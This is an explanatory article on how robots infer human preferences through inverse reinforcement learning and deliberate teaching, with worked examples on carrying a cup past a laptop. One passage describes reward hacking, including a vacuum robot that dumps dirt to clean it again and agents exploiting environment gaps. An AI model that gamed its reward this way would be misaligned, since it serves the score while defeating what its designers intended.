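# How Robots Learn Human Preferences: Watching People Compared with Being Taught

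## Two ways for a robot to learn what people want

Reward learning is the part of robotics and artificial intelligence in which a machine works out what a person wants from the person's behaviour, so that nobody has to write it all down. The robot can watch someone do an ordinary task, or the person can deliberately teach it. For example, someone who makes coffee every morning does it quickly and without comment. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) point out in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that watching such an efficient performance is an inefficient way for a robot to learn. A person who meant to teach would explain the steps, show where the spare coffee is, and show what to do when the pot has sat on the hot plate too long. The robot might ask what the button with the steam symbol does and then make a few bad cups under supervision. Little of this happens on a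 normal morning, partly because people who are good at making coffee rarely leave the pot on too long.

### The vocabulary, on one kitchen table

One part of the coffee job, carrying a full cup across a table with a laptop on it, is enough to explain the technical terms. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) uses this task for a robot arm, first in simulation and then with volunteers guiding a real arm by hand. A *state* describes the situation at one moment, including where the arm is, how far the cup tilts and where the laptop stands. In the paper's simulation, each state takes 109 numbers. An *action* is a move the robot can make from a state, and a *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every state. A *demonstration* is a recorded sequence of states and actions from which the robot learns.

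A *reward function* gives each state or action a number for how much the person wants it. Nobody could choose a separate number for every arrangement of 109 quantities, so researchers usually boil the state down to a handful of *features* and give each feature a *weight*. Merker and colleagues use four features: distance from the laptop, distance from the person sitting nearby, height above the table, and how upright the cup is. The reward of a state s is then a weighted sum,

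R(s) = θ₁φ₁(s) + θ₂φ₂(s) + … + θₖφₖ(s),

where each φ measures one feature and each θ is that feature's weight. The reward of a whole trip is the total over the states along the way. In the simplest set-up the robot starts out with the features and with a model of how its moves change the world, and lacks only the weights.

An example with invented numbers shows what a demonstration can reveal about a weight. Suppose a route loses 1 point for every step, plus an extra penalty for every step beside the laptop. The straight route takes four steps, two of them beside the laptop, and the route around the laptop takes six, none of them beside it.

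| Route | Steps | Steps beside the laptop | Total if the extra cost is 0.5 | Total if the extra cost is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight across | 4 | 2 | −5 | −8 |
| The way round | 6 | 0 | −6 | −6 |

Someone who takes the longer route shows that their penalty for a step beside the laptop is more than 1 extra point. They would take the same route whether it was 2 or 200, so if they always pick the better route, watching a hundred more trips across the same table wouldn't narrow it down. Real people make mistakes, so most methods assume that they are *noisily rational*, meaning that they choose better actions more often than worse ones, with a probability that rises exponentially with the action's value. Their mistakes then give the robot a little information about how close the decision was.

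Merker and colleagues also point out that a person concentrating on not spilling may pass the laptop at varying distances. Nobody can tell from the recordings whether that person doesn't care about the laptop or had no attention to spare for it.

Papers in this field often describe weights like these as a person's "values". Hadfield-Menell and colleagues present their work as formally defining the value alignment problem. They tested it on a simulated robot moving around a grid, where the human's values were three weights in one condition and ten in the other. In their worked example, the values are a single number representing the person's taste for paperclips over staples. "Preferences" is a better word for what such experiments measure. A robot that recovers four weights for carrying a cup has learned something useful about how a person likes cups carried, but the weights aren't evidence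 about anyone's moral values.

### Why infer a reward at all

Many engineers type the weights in themselves, but the result often goes wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues repeat a textbook example from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in which a vacuum robot is rewarded for the act of cleaning up dirt, so its best policy is to repeatedly dump the dirt out and clean it up again. Researchers call this reward hacking, and *AI Finds A Way* (2026) sorts the cases into two overlapping groups. In some, the scoring is at fault, as with the vacuum robot. In others, the scoring is reasonable, but a bug or gap in the training environment lets the agent skip the challenge, and the solution is to fix the environment. Learning the reward from people addresses bad scoring but doesn't fix flaws in the environment.

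Even hand-written rewards that work can be hard to arrive at. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports on eight publications whose authors described how they designed their reward functions. In all eight cases, they wrote a weighted sum, then adjusted the weights or features by trial and error until the learning algorithm produced driving they were happy with. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) conjectures that this process is slow and requires expertise in reinforcement learning (training an agent by reward) that many specialists in other fields lack. But the same paper argues for keeping the hand-written reward as a starting point, because people can often write a rough one easily, while learning one from scratch can take a great deal of data. On benchmarks built to provoke reward hacking, repairing the rough reward with human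 feedback did substantially better than learning one from scratch.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) looks for a reward function that explains observed behaviour, reversing ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts with a reward function and looks for a policy that earns a lot of reward. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) traces the idea back to Rudolf Kalman's 1964 work on control theory. Machine-learning researchers took up the version in Russell's three-page paper, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (1998). Part of the motivation was scientific, since people and animals have no reward function that anyone can inspect directly.

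Two years later, Andrew Ng and Russell developed three procedures for this in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They also encountered the general form of the laptop problem, since any given behaviour is optimal under many reward functions. One of these is always the function that gives zero to everything, under which nothing a person does is a mistake. In 2004, Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* applied the approach to tasks such as driving, where a person can show how to trade one aim off against another but would struggle to write down how much weight each should get.

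A robot could also copy the behaviour directly without learning a reward, which Osa and colleagues treat as the other main branch of learning from demonstrations. The advantage of learning the reward is that it still applies when the scene changes. If somebody moves the laptop, a robot that has memorised the path of a hand across the table has a problem, whereas one that has learned the reward weights can plan a new route. Osa and colleagues describe a four-legged robot whose designers recovered a reward for foot placement from expert demonstrations, which allowed it to plan its steps on different terrain.

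Hadfield-Menell and colleagues see two flaws in having a robot watch people, learn their reward function and act on it. The first is that the robot could adopt the reward as its own, so that after watching someone's mornings it wants coffee for itself. They consider this easy to fix by making the person's reward the robot's objective and using observation only to improve its estimate of that reward. The second flaw, which they think is harder to fix, is that inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) normally assumes the person is simply doing the task as well as possible. This assumption leaves no place for teaching, such as explaining, showing where the spare coffee is or letting the robot try, because these are all poor ways to get a cup of coffee made.

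### From watching to instruction

People reveal a lot about their preferences without thinking about robots. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of shoes lined up by a front door. Someone took the trouble to arrange them, so a robot that has never seen the person can still conclude that tidy shoes matter. Similarly, a pristine carpet next to a paved path suggests that someone wants the carpet kept clean. In both cases the robot learns purely by observation, and the person makes no extra effort to teach it.

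In an *expert demonstration*, the person does the task as well as possible and ignores what an observer learns from it. Even if they agreed to be recorded and wore motion-capture gear, the robot is still watching rather than being taught, because it gets the same information as it would have if it had simply watched them work.

An *instructive demonstration* is behaviour that the person chooses at least partly for what the robot will learn. Using the invented numbers again, suppose the person's true penalty for each step beside the laptop is 2 extra points. They could rearrange things so that the way round takes ten steps instead of six, then carry the cup straight past the laptop. The robot can then infer that the extra penalty is below 3, since otherwise the person would have taken the ten-step detour. Combined with the earlier trip, this puts the figure between 1 and 3. Even a month of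 watching the person at the unaltered table could not have revealed the upper limit. Sometimes the teacher also has to choose a route that is worse for them, for instance by swinging much wider of the laptop than they normally would. A robot that mistakes this for normal behaviour will overestimate how much the laptop matters.

Teaching can also be interactive. The robot can ask a question or offer two routes for the person to choose between. The person can push the arm aside while it is moving, hit the off switch, or say "keep away from the laptop". Jeon and colleagues treat all of these as choices from a set of options, which is often unstated. Someone who presses the off switch could have left the robot running, so they must have preferred stopping it to whatever it was about to do. The distinction between teaching and being watched is unclear here too, since a person who pushes a robot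 arm away from a laptop may only be trying to protect the laptop, not to teach the robot.

These signals differ in how far they narrow down what a person wants. Jeon and colleagues give the example of a robot crossing a room with a rug, where the reward has separate weights for staying off the rug, keeping it clean, and reaching the goal. If a person compares two routes that both end at the goal and picks the one that avoids the rug, the robot learns that the rug is bad to walk on but learns nothing about the goal. One full demonstration settles the direction of all three weights. However, a demonstration takes longer to give than a choice between two pictures, and Jeon and colleagues note that a robot could consider how much human time each answer takes when deciding what to ask for.

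### Four meanings of "faster"

The claim that robots learn faster from being taught than from watching people is ambiguous. "Faster" can mean that the robot needs fewer examples, that the person spends less time, that the robot loses less reward while learning, or that the computer does less work. A method can do better on one of these measures and worse on another.

The research mostly measures *sample efficiency*, which is how few examples a learner needs to reach a given performance. Experimenters often fix the number of examples instead and measure how well the robot does, as Merker and colleagues did in their user study. Twelve people gave three demonstrations per task under each of three conditions: with no guidance, after seeing the robot's own attempt, or after the robot had named the feature it was unsure about. On a scale where 1 is the full range of possible reward, the robot gained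 an average of 0.021 when it named the feature, but lost 0.018 with no guidance and 0.016 when people had watched its attempt. These changes are small, and most of the difference between conditions came from how the robot used the demonstrations. It gave extra weight to the feature it had asked about, and when the researchers applied the same weighting in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. The robot's knowledge of which feature a demonstration was about seems to have mattered at least as much as any change in the demonstration itself.

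Demonstrations took about as long with the named feature (16.6 seconds) as without guidance (17.3 seconds), and the volunteers rated the workload about the same. The study fixed the number of demonstrations in advance, so it could not show whether people would have saved time by stopping once the robot had learned enough.

The number of examples can also understate the human work involved. Somebody has to put the cup back after every trip and start again after every failure. In *Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations* (2025), which tracked human time, people failed at least five times on average while producing ten successful demonstrations. More examples can also mean less labour. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *EgoHumanoid-V2*, trained a robot to copy movements, not to infer a reward. It got nearly the same result on a curtain-pulling task from 200 recordings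 of people as from 50 remote-controlled robot runs, and the recordings took about 27% less human work. Such measurements used to be rare. Johns (2021), in *Back to Reality for Imitation Learning*, reviewed 19 papers from the 2020 Conference on Robot Learning in which a robot learned a task from demonstrations, and found none that plotted success against human time or time on the clock. Thirteen of the 19 methods would have needed the scene reset regularly in real use, most likely by hand.

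The person loses some reward while teaching if the instructive way to carry the cup is slower than the normal way. The robot can then lose more by acting on its estimate instead of the true reward function, and this loss is called *regret*. A robot can get the weights wrong and still have no regret. If it believes the laptop penalty is 50 points a step, it will take the same six-step route as a robot that knows the penalty is 2, so its regret at that table is zero. If the detour took ten steps, the mistake would reduce the reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues scored their simulated robots on regret and on two measures of how close the inferred reward came to the real one. The three scores agreed only loosely, so an estimate that is better on one measure need not be better on another.

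The amount of computation required is the drawback that people outside the field are least likely to notice. Inferring a reward from behaviour already requires working out what a sensible person would do under each of many candidate rewards. Choosing the best lesson requires more computation, because the teacher has to predict what the robot will conclude from every available demonstration. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues solved this exactly for the paperclips and staples. For the robot on the grid, calculating the regret that each possible demonstration would lead to took too much computation, so they used a substitute that was easier to compute.

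## How a robot infers preferences from ordinary behaviour

If someone does a task as well as possible and carries a cup around a laptop, they must value that route at least as much as the straight one. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) compares every action the robot observes with every alternative in this way, then looks for reward weights that agree with all the comparisons.

### From an action to an inequality

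The value of a move depends on what it leads to, so the robot has to look ahead. Suppose that in state s the person takes action a when they could have taken b. For each of the two, the robot uses its model of the world to predict what would follow if the person acted as well as possible from then on, and it adds up the features along the way. For action a this gives a list of totals, one per feature:

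μ(s,a) = the expected value of φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …

Here φ(s₀), φ(s₁) and so on are the features of the successive states, and γ is the *discount factor*, a number below 1 that makes later steps count for less. Since the reward is a weighted sum of features, the value of action a is the same weighted sum of the totals in μ(s,a). If w stands for the list of weights, then a is at least as good as b when

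w · (μ(s,a) − μ(s,b)) ≥ 0.

The dot means that the robot multiplies each weight by the matching entry and adds the results. Ng and Russell derived this condition, and Brown and Niekum (2019) give it in this form in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

If we ignore the discount, the way round in the laptop table example takes 6 steps, none of them beside the laptop, while the straight route takes 4 steps, including 2 beside it. Subtracting the straight route's totals from those of the way round gives (2, −2). If each step has a weight of −1 and each step beside the laptop has an unknown extra penalty of p, the inequality becomes −2 + 2p ≥ 0, so p is at least 1, as before.

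Each inequality rules out all the possible weights on one side of a flat boundary. All the boundaries pass through zero, so no inequality rules out the reward that gives zero to everything. Ng and Russell therefore needed a rule for picking one reward from those left over. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, they favoured rewards under which the person's action beats the next best one by a wide margin, as well as small rewards that are zero in most states. These are sensible guesses about what rewards tend to look like, but the person's behaviour is not evidence for them.

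In practice the robot has a few recorded trips and doesn't know what the person would do in every state. Ng and Russell's procedure for this case starts with a random policy and finds reward weights that make the person's trips score higher than that policy by as much as possible. It then works out the best policy for those weights, adds it to the list of policies to compare against, and repeats. Each round requires solving an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, which makes the method slow.

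### Allowing for mistakes

A single slip wrecks the inequalities. If someone takes the way round nine times and the straight route once, the robot concludes that p is at least 1 and also at most 1. Bayesian IRL, which Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir introduced in 2007, replaces the hard cuts with probabilities. It assumes that the person is noisily rational, so under a reward function R the probability of the recorded choices D is

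P(D | R) = the product, over every recorded pair (s,a), of exp(αQ(s,a)) / Σ_b exp(αQ(s,b)).

Q(s,a) is the value under R of taking action a and acting optimally afterwards, and the sum in the denominator runs over all the actions available in that state. α measures how reliable the person is. When α is zero, the person chooses at random. As α grows toward infinity, the probability of any reward under which another action would have been better falls to zero, leaving only the rewards that satisfy the inequalities. The robot multiplies P(D | R) by its *prior*, P(R), which is the probability it gave each reward before watching, and rescales the results so that they add to 1.

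For example, suppose the robot assigns equal probability to laptop penalties of 0.5, 2 and 4, and treats each trip as one choice between the two routes, with α = 1.

| Extra penalty | Chance of taking the way round | Belief after 10 trips round | Belief after 9 trips round and 1 straight across |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 27% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 2 | 88% | 22% | 94% |
| 4 | 99.8% | 78% | 6% |

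The one lapse changes the robot's estimate because someone with a penalty of 4 would hardly ever take the straight route. However, the calculation depends on knowing α, the person's reliability. A person with a penalty of 3 who is half as reliable would behave at this table exactly like a person with a penalty of 2, so a robot that doesn't know how reliable people are can't use their lapses to tell the two apart.

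Maximum-entropy IRL, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, applies the same idea to whole trips. When moves have predictable results, the probability of a trip is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. The method gets its name because this formula gives the most random (highest-entropy) distribution over trips that matches the person's average feature totals.

### The same policy seen from two starting points

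Brown and Niekum use a grid of six cells, in two rows of three, to show how much a demonstration can leave uncertain. The top left cell ends the task, the top middle cell is grey, and the rest are white. The reward has two weights, w₀ for a white cell and w₁ for a grey one, and the discount factor is 0.9. The person avoids the grey cell wherever they start. Even from the top right corner, where the end is two moves away through the grey cell, they go down, along the bottom row and up again.

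Anyone who knew this whole policy could work out the full set of weights that make it optimal, which Brown and Niekum call its *behavioural equivalence class*. White cells can't have a positive weight, or the person would stay on the grid collecting reward. The other condition comes from the top right corner, where the long route is worth w₀(1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴) and the short one is worth w₀ + γw₁ + γ²w₀. The long route is at least as good when

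w₁ ≤ (1 + γ² + γ³)w₀ = 2.539w₀.

So if a white cell costs 1 point, a grey cell must cost at least 2.539.

Now suppose the robot sees only a trip from the bottom right corner. The person walks left along the bottom row and then up to the end. Turning up one cell earlier would have taken them through the grey cell in the same number of moves. From this the robot learns only that grey is no better than white, or w₁ ≤ w₀ ≤ 0. It could settle on a penalty of 2 for the grey cell, and it would then match the person from anywhere in the bottom row. From the top right corner, though, it would walk straight through the grey cell. If the true penalty is 3, the robot loses about 0.41 points each time it does this.

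As with the laptop table, repeating the same trip adds no information if the person makes no mistakes, because the same action in the same state produces the same inequality. A single trip from the top right corner would have narrowed the set as much as knowing the entire policy would. Someone going about their business starts wherever they happen to be, but a teacher can choose that corner. Most of Brown and Niekum's paper is about an algorithm for making such choices.

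### How many trips are enough

Theorists have tried to say how long a robot would have to watch. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, bound the number of trips it takes to see every state that the person ever visits. Let p now be the chance that a trip includes the rarest of these states. The probability that a given state is still missing after N independent trips is at most (1 − p)^N, so with S states the probability that anything is missing is at most S(1 − p)^N. To keep this below δ, it is enough to have

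N ≥ (1/p) ln(S/δ).

If a morning routine covers 20 states and one of them, a coffee pot left too long on the hot plate, comes up one morning in 100, then by the formula the robot would need to watch about 600 mornings to be 95% sure of having seen every state. That figure is cautious, but the robot would still need about 300 mornings to be 95% sure of having seen just the neglected pot. A teacher could show it that state on the first day by leaving the pot on the hot plate.

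Even if a robot sees what a person does in every state, many rewards can explain that behaviour. Much of the theory therefore concerns how many samples a robot needs to estimate the whole set of consistent rewards. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) reviews this work, which now includes a minimax lower bound (a number of samples that no algorithm can improve on in the worst case) and an algorithm that matches it. But the lower bound assumes a generative model, meaning a simulator that the robot can query from any state, which a robot watching someone's kitchen doesn't have. For robots that have only recordings, the paper describes work that replaces the exact set with a smaller set inside it and a larger one around it, and proves that these are the tightest that can be learned.

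### Doubts that more watching cannot settle

Some of the remaining ambiguity is harmless. Someone who always picks the best action would make the same choices if every weight were doubled or, in a task of fixed length, if the same constant were added to the reward of every state. In the six-cell grid, the constant does matter because arriving ends the task. If every cell gave 5 more points, the best policy would be never to arrive.

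Other doubts remain because the robot has seen the person in only one setting, and observing them in new settings can remove those doubts. According to *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), the reward can be identified if the person is fully rational and the agent can design a sequence of tasks for them. The robot can also create new situations by working alongside the person, though it is then no longer only an observer. In *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (2021), the robot commits to a policy, watches how an optimal partner responds, then commits to a different one. Under certain assumptions, it can check whether a candidate reward is the true one up to scale and an added constant.

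A robot may also lack the right features. If it has no feature for the distance to the laptop, it cannot learn from any number of trips to keep away from laptops in general. Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, define *teaching risk* as a measure of how bad a policy could be while looking optimal to a learner with the wrong features. They propose that the expert give the learner better features.

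### Telling a preference from a mistake

All these methods assume that the robot knows how the person turns wants into actions, whether the person does so perfectly or with some noise. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They split a person into a reward function and a *planner*, which turns the reward into behaviour, biases included. They also assume the robot knows the person's policy perfectly, so it has nothing left to learn from watching, and ask which combinations of planner and reward would produce that policy.

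Any reward function can explain a person's behaviour, given a suitable assumption about how they plan. Someone who always carries the cup round the laptop may be a good planner who cares about the laptop. They may instead want nothing and take that route out of habit, or have a reward function that gives a point for each move they make. They may also want coffee on the laptop but always choose the worst way to get it. All four explanations fit every trip the robot will ever see. If the robot can't rule out any reward function, then whatever it does, there is one under which its regret is at least half the maximum possible.

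A robot cannot rule out the last three explanations, silly as they seem, by preferring simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. By this measure, the habit and the point-per-move reward are very simple, because each consists of the policy plus a line or two of code. The inept laptop-hater is about as simple as the careful carrier, because their descriptions differ only by two minus signs.

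A weaker step in the argument that simplicity leads the robot astray is the conjecture that the sensible explanation is much longer than the silly ones. The main evidence for it is how intricate human biases are. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for things, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. But those biases are part of the behaviour too, so any program that reproduces the behaviour has to be complicated, and the sensible explanation could still be the shortest. The explanation that the person would rather ruin the laptop would then lose by only a couple of symbols, which is very weak evidence for something as important as whether a person wants a thing or its opposite.

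Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observation alone can't give the robot the *normative assumptions* it needs, meaning beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Teaching also depends on such assumptions, because a lesson is also behaviour, and a robot that learns from it assumes that the person wants to be understood and is reasonably good at teaching. In the game that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose, teaching emerges because both players play optimally, which is also an assumption about the planner. A person could tell the robot which of their actions were mistakes, but the robot would have to decide whether to believe them, and people's judgements of their own values can shift with the order of the questions. Teaching can remove the doubts that come from too few settings or from missing features. Someone who has agreed to give a lesson is also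 probably trying to be clear, so the robot's assumption about them may be safer than usual.

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) found that when a person is systematically irrational, a robot that treats their errors as random can do worse than one that ignores their behaviour and keeps its prior beliefs about their preferences. But a robot with a correct model of the irrationality can learn more from an irrational person than from a perfectly rational one.

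### Learning from several people who each get something wrong

One fairly modest assumption is that a person's behaviour is within some limit of optimal. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) set such a limit, ε, for each demonstrator and find every reward under which that person's behaviour falls short of the best by no more than ε. They then keep only the rewards that meet this condition for every demonstrator.

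Adding a demonstrator never enlarges the set of rewards that are still possible. The set is certain to shrink if the newcomer shows state-action pairs that nobody has shown before and is good enough. Specifically, ε must be smaller than the share of time the newcomer spends on new pairs, divided by the number of pairs already shown. For example, if the earlier recordings cover 50 pairs and the newcomer spends a tenth of their time on new ones, ε must be below 0.002, on a scale where the rewards of all pairs add up to 1. This condition is very strict, but the set can also shrink when it isn't met.

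The researchers tested the method on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that work as shortcuts. In the harder test, each simulated demonstrator knew about only one portal and ignored the rest. The researchers recorded 100 trips from each demonstrator, then measured how far the truly optimal behaviour fell short of the best possible score under the recovered reward, where zero is ideal. This shortfall dropped from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with 20. Maximum-entropy IRL hardly improved on the same data, from 0.564 to 0.550, because it tends to give high rewards to whatever people do often, and 19 of the 20 demonstrators walked past any given portal.

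In another version, each demonstrator knew one more portal than the last, until the final one knew them all. Maximum-entropy IRL did improve here, from 0.594 to 0.330, but the new method improved more, from 0.428 to 0.002. Kim and colleagues also tried the method on a small language model learning to use five arithmetic tools from demonstrators who each understood one tool. The learned scores were higher for the correct answer than for a nearly correct one 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with all five. The maximum-entropy version averaged 32%, below the 50% expected by chance.

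All of these demonstrators were artificial, and the method requires someone to supply ε. If ε is unknown, the researchers suggest starting with a generous limit and tightening it while checking the results.

### Getting by with few demonstrations

Current systems can learn from far fewer demonstrations than older ones, and *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the largest gaps. GRACE uses a language model to write the reward function as a Python program. The model receives trajectories from an expert and from an agent acting at random, and proposes programs that should score the expert's states higher. The system then keeps the best programs, gives the model the states they scored wrongly, prompts it for corrected versions, and repeats. Finally, an agent learns to earn reward from the winning program through ordinary reinforcement learning.

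On BabyAI, a set of simulated puzzles with coloured balls, keys and doors, GRACE used 8 expert trajectories per task, while the comparison method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), used 2,000. GAIL trains a neural network to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the agent's, and rewards the agent when the network classifies its behaviour as the expert's. The table gives success rates on some of the tasks for both methods and for an agent trained on the true reward.

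| Task | GAIL, 2,000 trajectories | GRACE, 8 trajectories | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the red ball | 35% | 100% | 100% |
| Open two doors | 37% | 100% | 100% |
| Pick up an object by location | 0% | 26% | 21% |
| Place an object between others (new task) | 1% | 9% | 9% |
| Open the matching door (new task) | 20% | 35% | 79% |
| One reward for many tasks | 31% | 92% | 95% |

Eight trajectories are far too few to rule out all the wrong rewards. A program that checked for some coincidence in the eight final positions would separate the expert from the random agent just as well as one that checked whether the agent had reached the red ball. The language model mostly doesn't propose programs like the first, because it has learned from an enormous amount of human text and code what goals tend to look like. In the Bayesian formula, this knowledge goes into the prior P(R), and the trajectories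 are needed only to select among the few rewards that the prior makes plausible. The method therefore still depends on a lot of human data, but people produced most of it earlier, for other purposes. The danger is that, for a person with unusual preferences, the same prior would pull the robot towards what most people want.

Sapora and colleagues invented some new tasks in case the model had already seen solutions to the public ones. GRACE's reward worked much less well than the true reward on the matching-door task, though even the true reward hardly helped on the placing task. The comparison with GAIL is less even than it looks from the trajectory counts, because GRACE's programs read a grid of codes for each object's type and colour, while GAIL's network worked from images. The expert in BabyAI was a bot that solves the puzzles by algorithm, so these results involve no human behaviour.

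Prior knowledge also helped less on tasks poorly suited to language. In simulations of walking robots, GRACE needed about 2,000 calls to a language model per task. It beat GAIL with 200 trajectories on a four-legged robot but lost to it on a humanoid, probably because the language model could not reliably interpret the long lists of numbers that describe a humanoid's body.

A robot can also make up for a shortage of demonstrations by practising. In *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation*, Han, Nemekhbold and colleagues (2026) trained real robot arms without a language model or any earlier training. The robot received camera images and arm positions from the demonstrations, but not the commands that had produced the movements. It learned a reward that gives high scores to moment-to-moment changes like those in the demonstrations and low scores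 to those from its own attempts. It also learned to predict the results of its actions and used these predictions to plan.

With 10 demonstrations of picking up a block and putting it down past a line, the robot reached 82% success in under 40 minutes, including the time people spent resetting the block. A method that copies the demonstrated movements reached 12%, even though it also had the commands. Reinforcement learning with a reward supplied by the researchers never succeeded with the same amount of practice. Early on, the robot would miss the block and carry on with the rest of the movement, as the copying method did. After about ten minutes, it learned to try the grasp again.

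The 82% comes from the best saved version of the robot, which the researchers identified afterwards by testing. The last version managed 68%. In a simpler task, pushing a block, the best version succeeded every time, but the last one succeeded only 62% of the time, well below the copying method's 94%. Someone using the system at home would have no easy way to know when to stop the training.

Han and colleagues also tested the robot with only video from a camera fixed to the table. It pushed the block successfully 63% of the time, compared with 26% for copying. The videos showed the robot's own arm, controlled by a human operator, rather than a person working in a kitchen. The system can't yet learn from a body unlike its own, so someone still has to use the robot to demonstrate each task.

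## Why well-chosen examples teach faster

Suppose someone carrying a cup will detour around a laptop only if this adds no more than 37 centimetres to the trip. A robot knows only that the limit is between 0 and 1 metre, and has to find it to within a centimetre. Each time the person chooses whether to take a detour, the robot learns only whether that detour is above or below the limit.

If the robot watches the person at random forks, with detours anywhere from 0 to 1 metre, the person's limit must lie between the longest detour they accept and the shortest one they refuse. After n forks, the detours divide the metre into n + 1 gaps with an average width of 1/(n + 1) metres. The limit is more likely to fall in a wide gap than a narrow one, so the gap around it averages about 2/(n + 1) metres, twice the figure Zhu (2013) uses for the robot's uncertainty in *Machine Teaching for Bayesian Learners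 in the Exponential Family*. The robot therefore has to watch about 200 choices to narrow the gap to a centimetre.

A robot that could choose the forks would start with a detour of 50 centimetres. When the person refused, it would try 25 centimetres and keep halving the gap. Seven questions would narrow the gap to 1/128 of a metre, just under a centimetre. Someone who already knows the limit can narrow the gap to one centimetre with two examples, by accepting a detour of 36.5 centimetres and refusing one of 37.5.

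| Width of the remaining gap | Random forks | Forks the robot chooses | Forks a teacher chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 centimetres | about 19 | 4 | 2 |
| 1 centimetre | about 199 | 7 | 2 |
| 1 millimetre | about 1,999 | 10 | 2 |

Zhu, Singla and colleagues (2018), in *An Overview of Machine Teaching*, use the same example to introduce *machine teaching*, the study of how to choose training examples for a learner when the teacher already knows the answer. They also ask why such a teacher would use examples when the teacher could tell the robot "37 centimetres". One reason is that people often know how they would decide each case but can't put the rule into a form that a machine can use. However, such a person would first have to find their own limit, perhaps by imagining a detour of 50 centimetres, then 25, and so on. The robot then sees two examples instead of seven, but the person may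 have thought about just as many forks as if the robot had asked.

The lesson also depends on the person making no mistakes. Noisily rational people are least reliable close to their limit, which is where the teacher's two examples are. If someone accepts a detour 10 centimetres below their limit 88% of the time, the usual exponential rule implies that they accept one half a centimetre below it only 52% of the time. A robot that treats the two examples as ordinary noisy choices would learn almost nothing from them. The halving method has a similar weakness, and *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) states its advantage over random examples only for the case without noise. Zhu considers a learner with poor eyesight, who finds examples harder to learn from the closer together they are. The best lesson for this learner still has two examples, but they are further apart and leave some uncertainty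 about the limit.

### The fewest examples that will do

Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, turned this kind of counting into a general measure. They call a rule that sorts every case into yes or no a *concept*, and "accept detours up to 37 centimetres" is one. To teach a concept, the teacher needs a set of examples that fits this concept and no other. The *teaching dimension* of a class of concepts C is the size of the smallest such set for whichever concept is hardest to teach:

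TD(C) = max over c in C of (the size of the smallest set of examples that fits only c).

If the limit is always a whole number of centimetres, the teaching dimension is 2, because someone who accepts 37 and refuses 38 leaves only one possible limit. The definition requires the examples to work for every learner that never contradicts what it has seen. This prevents the teacher and learner from cheating with a code, such as agreeing in advance that the position of the first example stands for the answer.

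More complicated rules need more examples. Suppose a person allows cups only inside a certain rectangle on a table divided into small squares. The teacher can show this with six examples: the squares at two opposite corners, where a cup is allowed, and the two squares just outside each of those corners, where it isn't. The number stays at six however large the rectangle is. For a box with d dimensions, the teaching dimension is 2 + 2d.

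Some simple rules take many examples to teach. Suppose a table has 50 places for a cup, and the person either minds cups in exactly one of them or doesn't mind at all. If they mind one place, a single example is enough to show which. If they don't mind at all, they have to put the cup in all 50 places, because each example rules out only one of the other possibilities. A robot watching random placements would need about 225 on average to see all 50 places. A robot that asked about each place in turn would need only 50, so in this case teaching is no faster than answering the robot's questions. Goldman and Kearns show that the teaching dimension is never higher than the number of questions a learner would need in the worst case, since the answers to those questions make a complete lesson.

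Finding the shortest lesson can be hard even when that lesson is short. Each example rules out some of the wrong concepts, and the teacher wants the fewest examples that together rule out all of them. Computer scientists call this the *set cover* problem, and nobody knows a fast method that always solves it exactly. A simple approximation is to keep choosing the example that rules out the most remaining wrong concepts. This lesson can be longer than the shortest one, but only by a factor that grows slowly (logarithmically) with the number of wrong concepts.

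### Choosing where a demonstration starts

A robot that learns by inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) has to find several weights at once instead of a single limit, but the best examples are still close decisions. In *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks*, Cakmak and Lopes (2012) illustrate this with a teacher who wants an agent to travel through green areas on its way to a target. From one starting point, the teacher can show this preference clearly by following a green road. A trip from a second starting point would reveal nothing, and one from a third would show only that the teacher prefers shorter roads.

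Their algorithm finds good starting points automatically. Each action in a demonstration gives the robot inequalities that the weights must satisfy. The algorithm scatters random points through the space of possible weights and measures the robot's uncertainty by the share that satisfy every inequality so far. For each possible starting point, it works out the best trip under the true weights and checks how many points would remain if the robot saw that trip. It adds the trip that would leave the fewest to the lesson, and repeats until the remaining share is small enough. If there is only one best trip from each starting point, this procedure rules out at least 63% as much of the space as the best possible lesson with the same number of trips.

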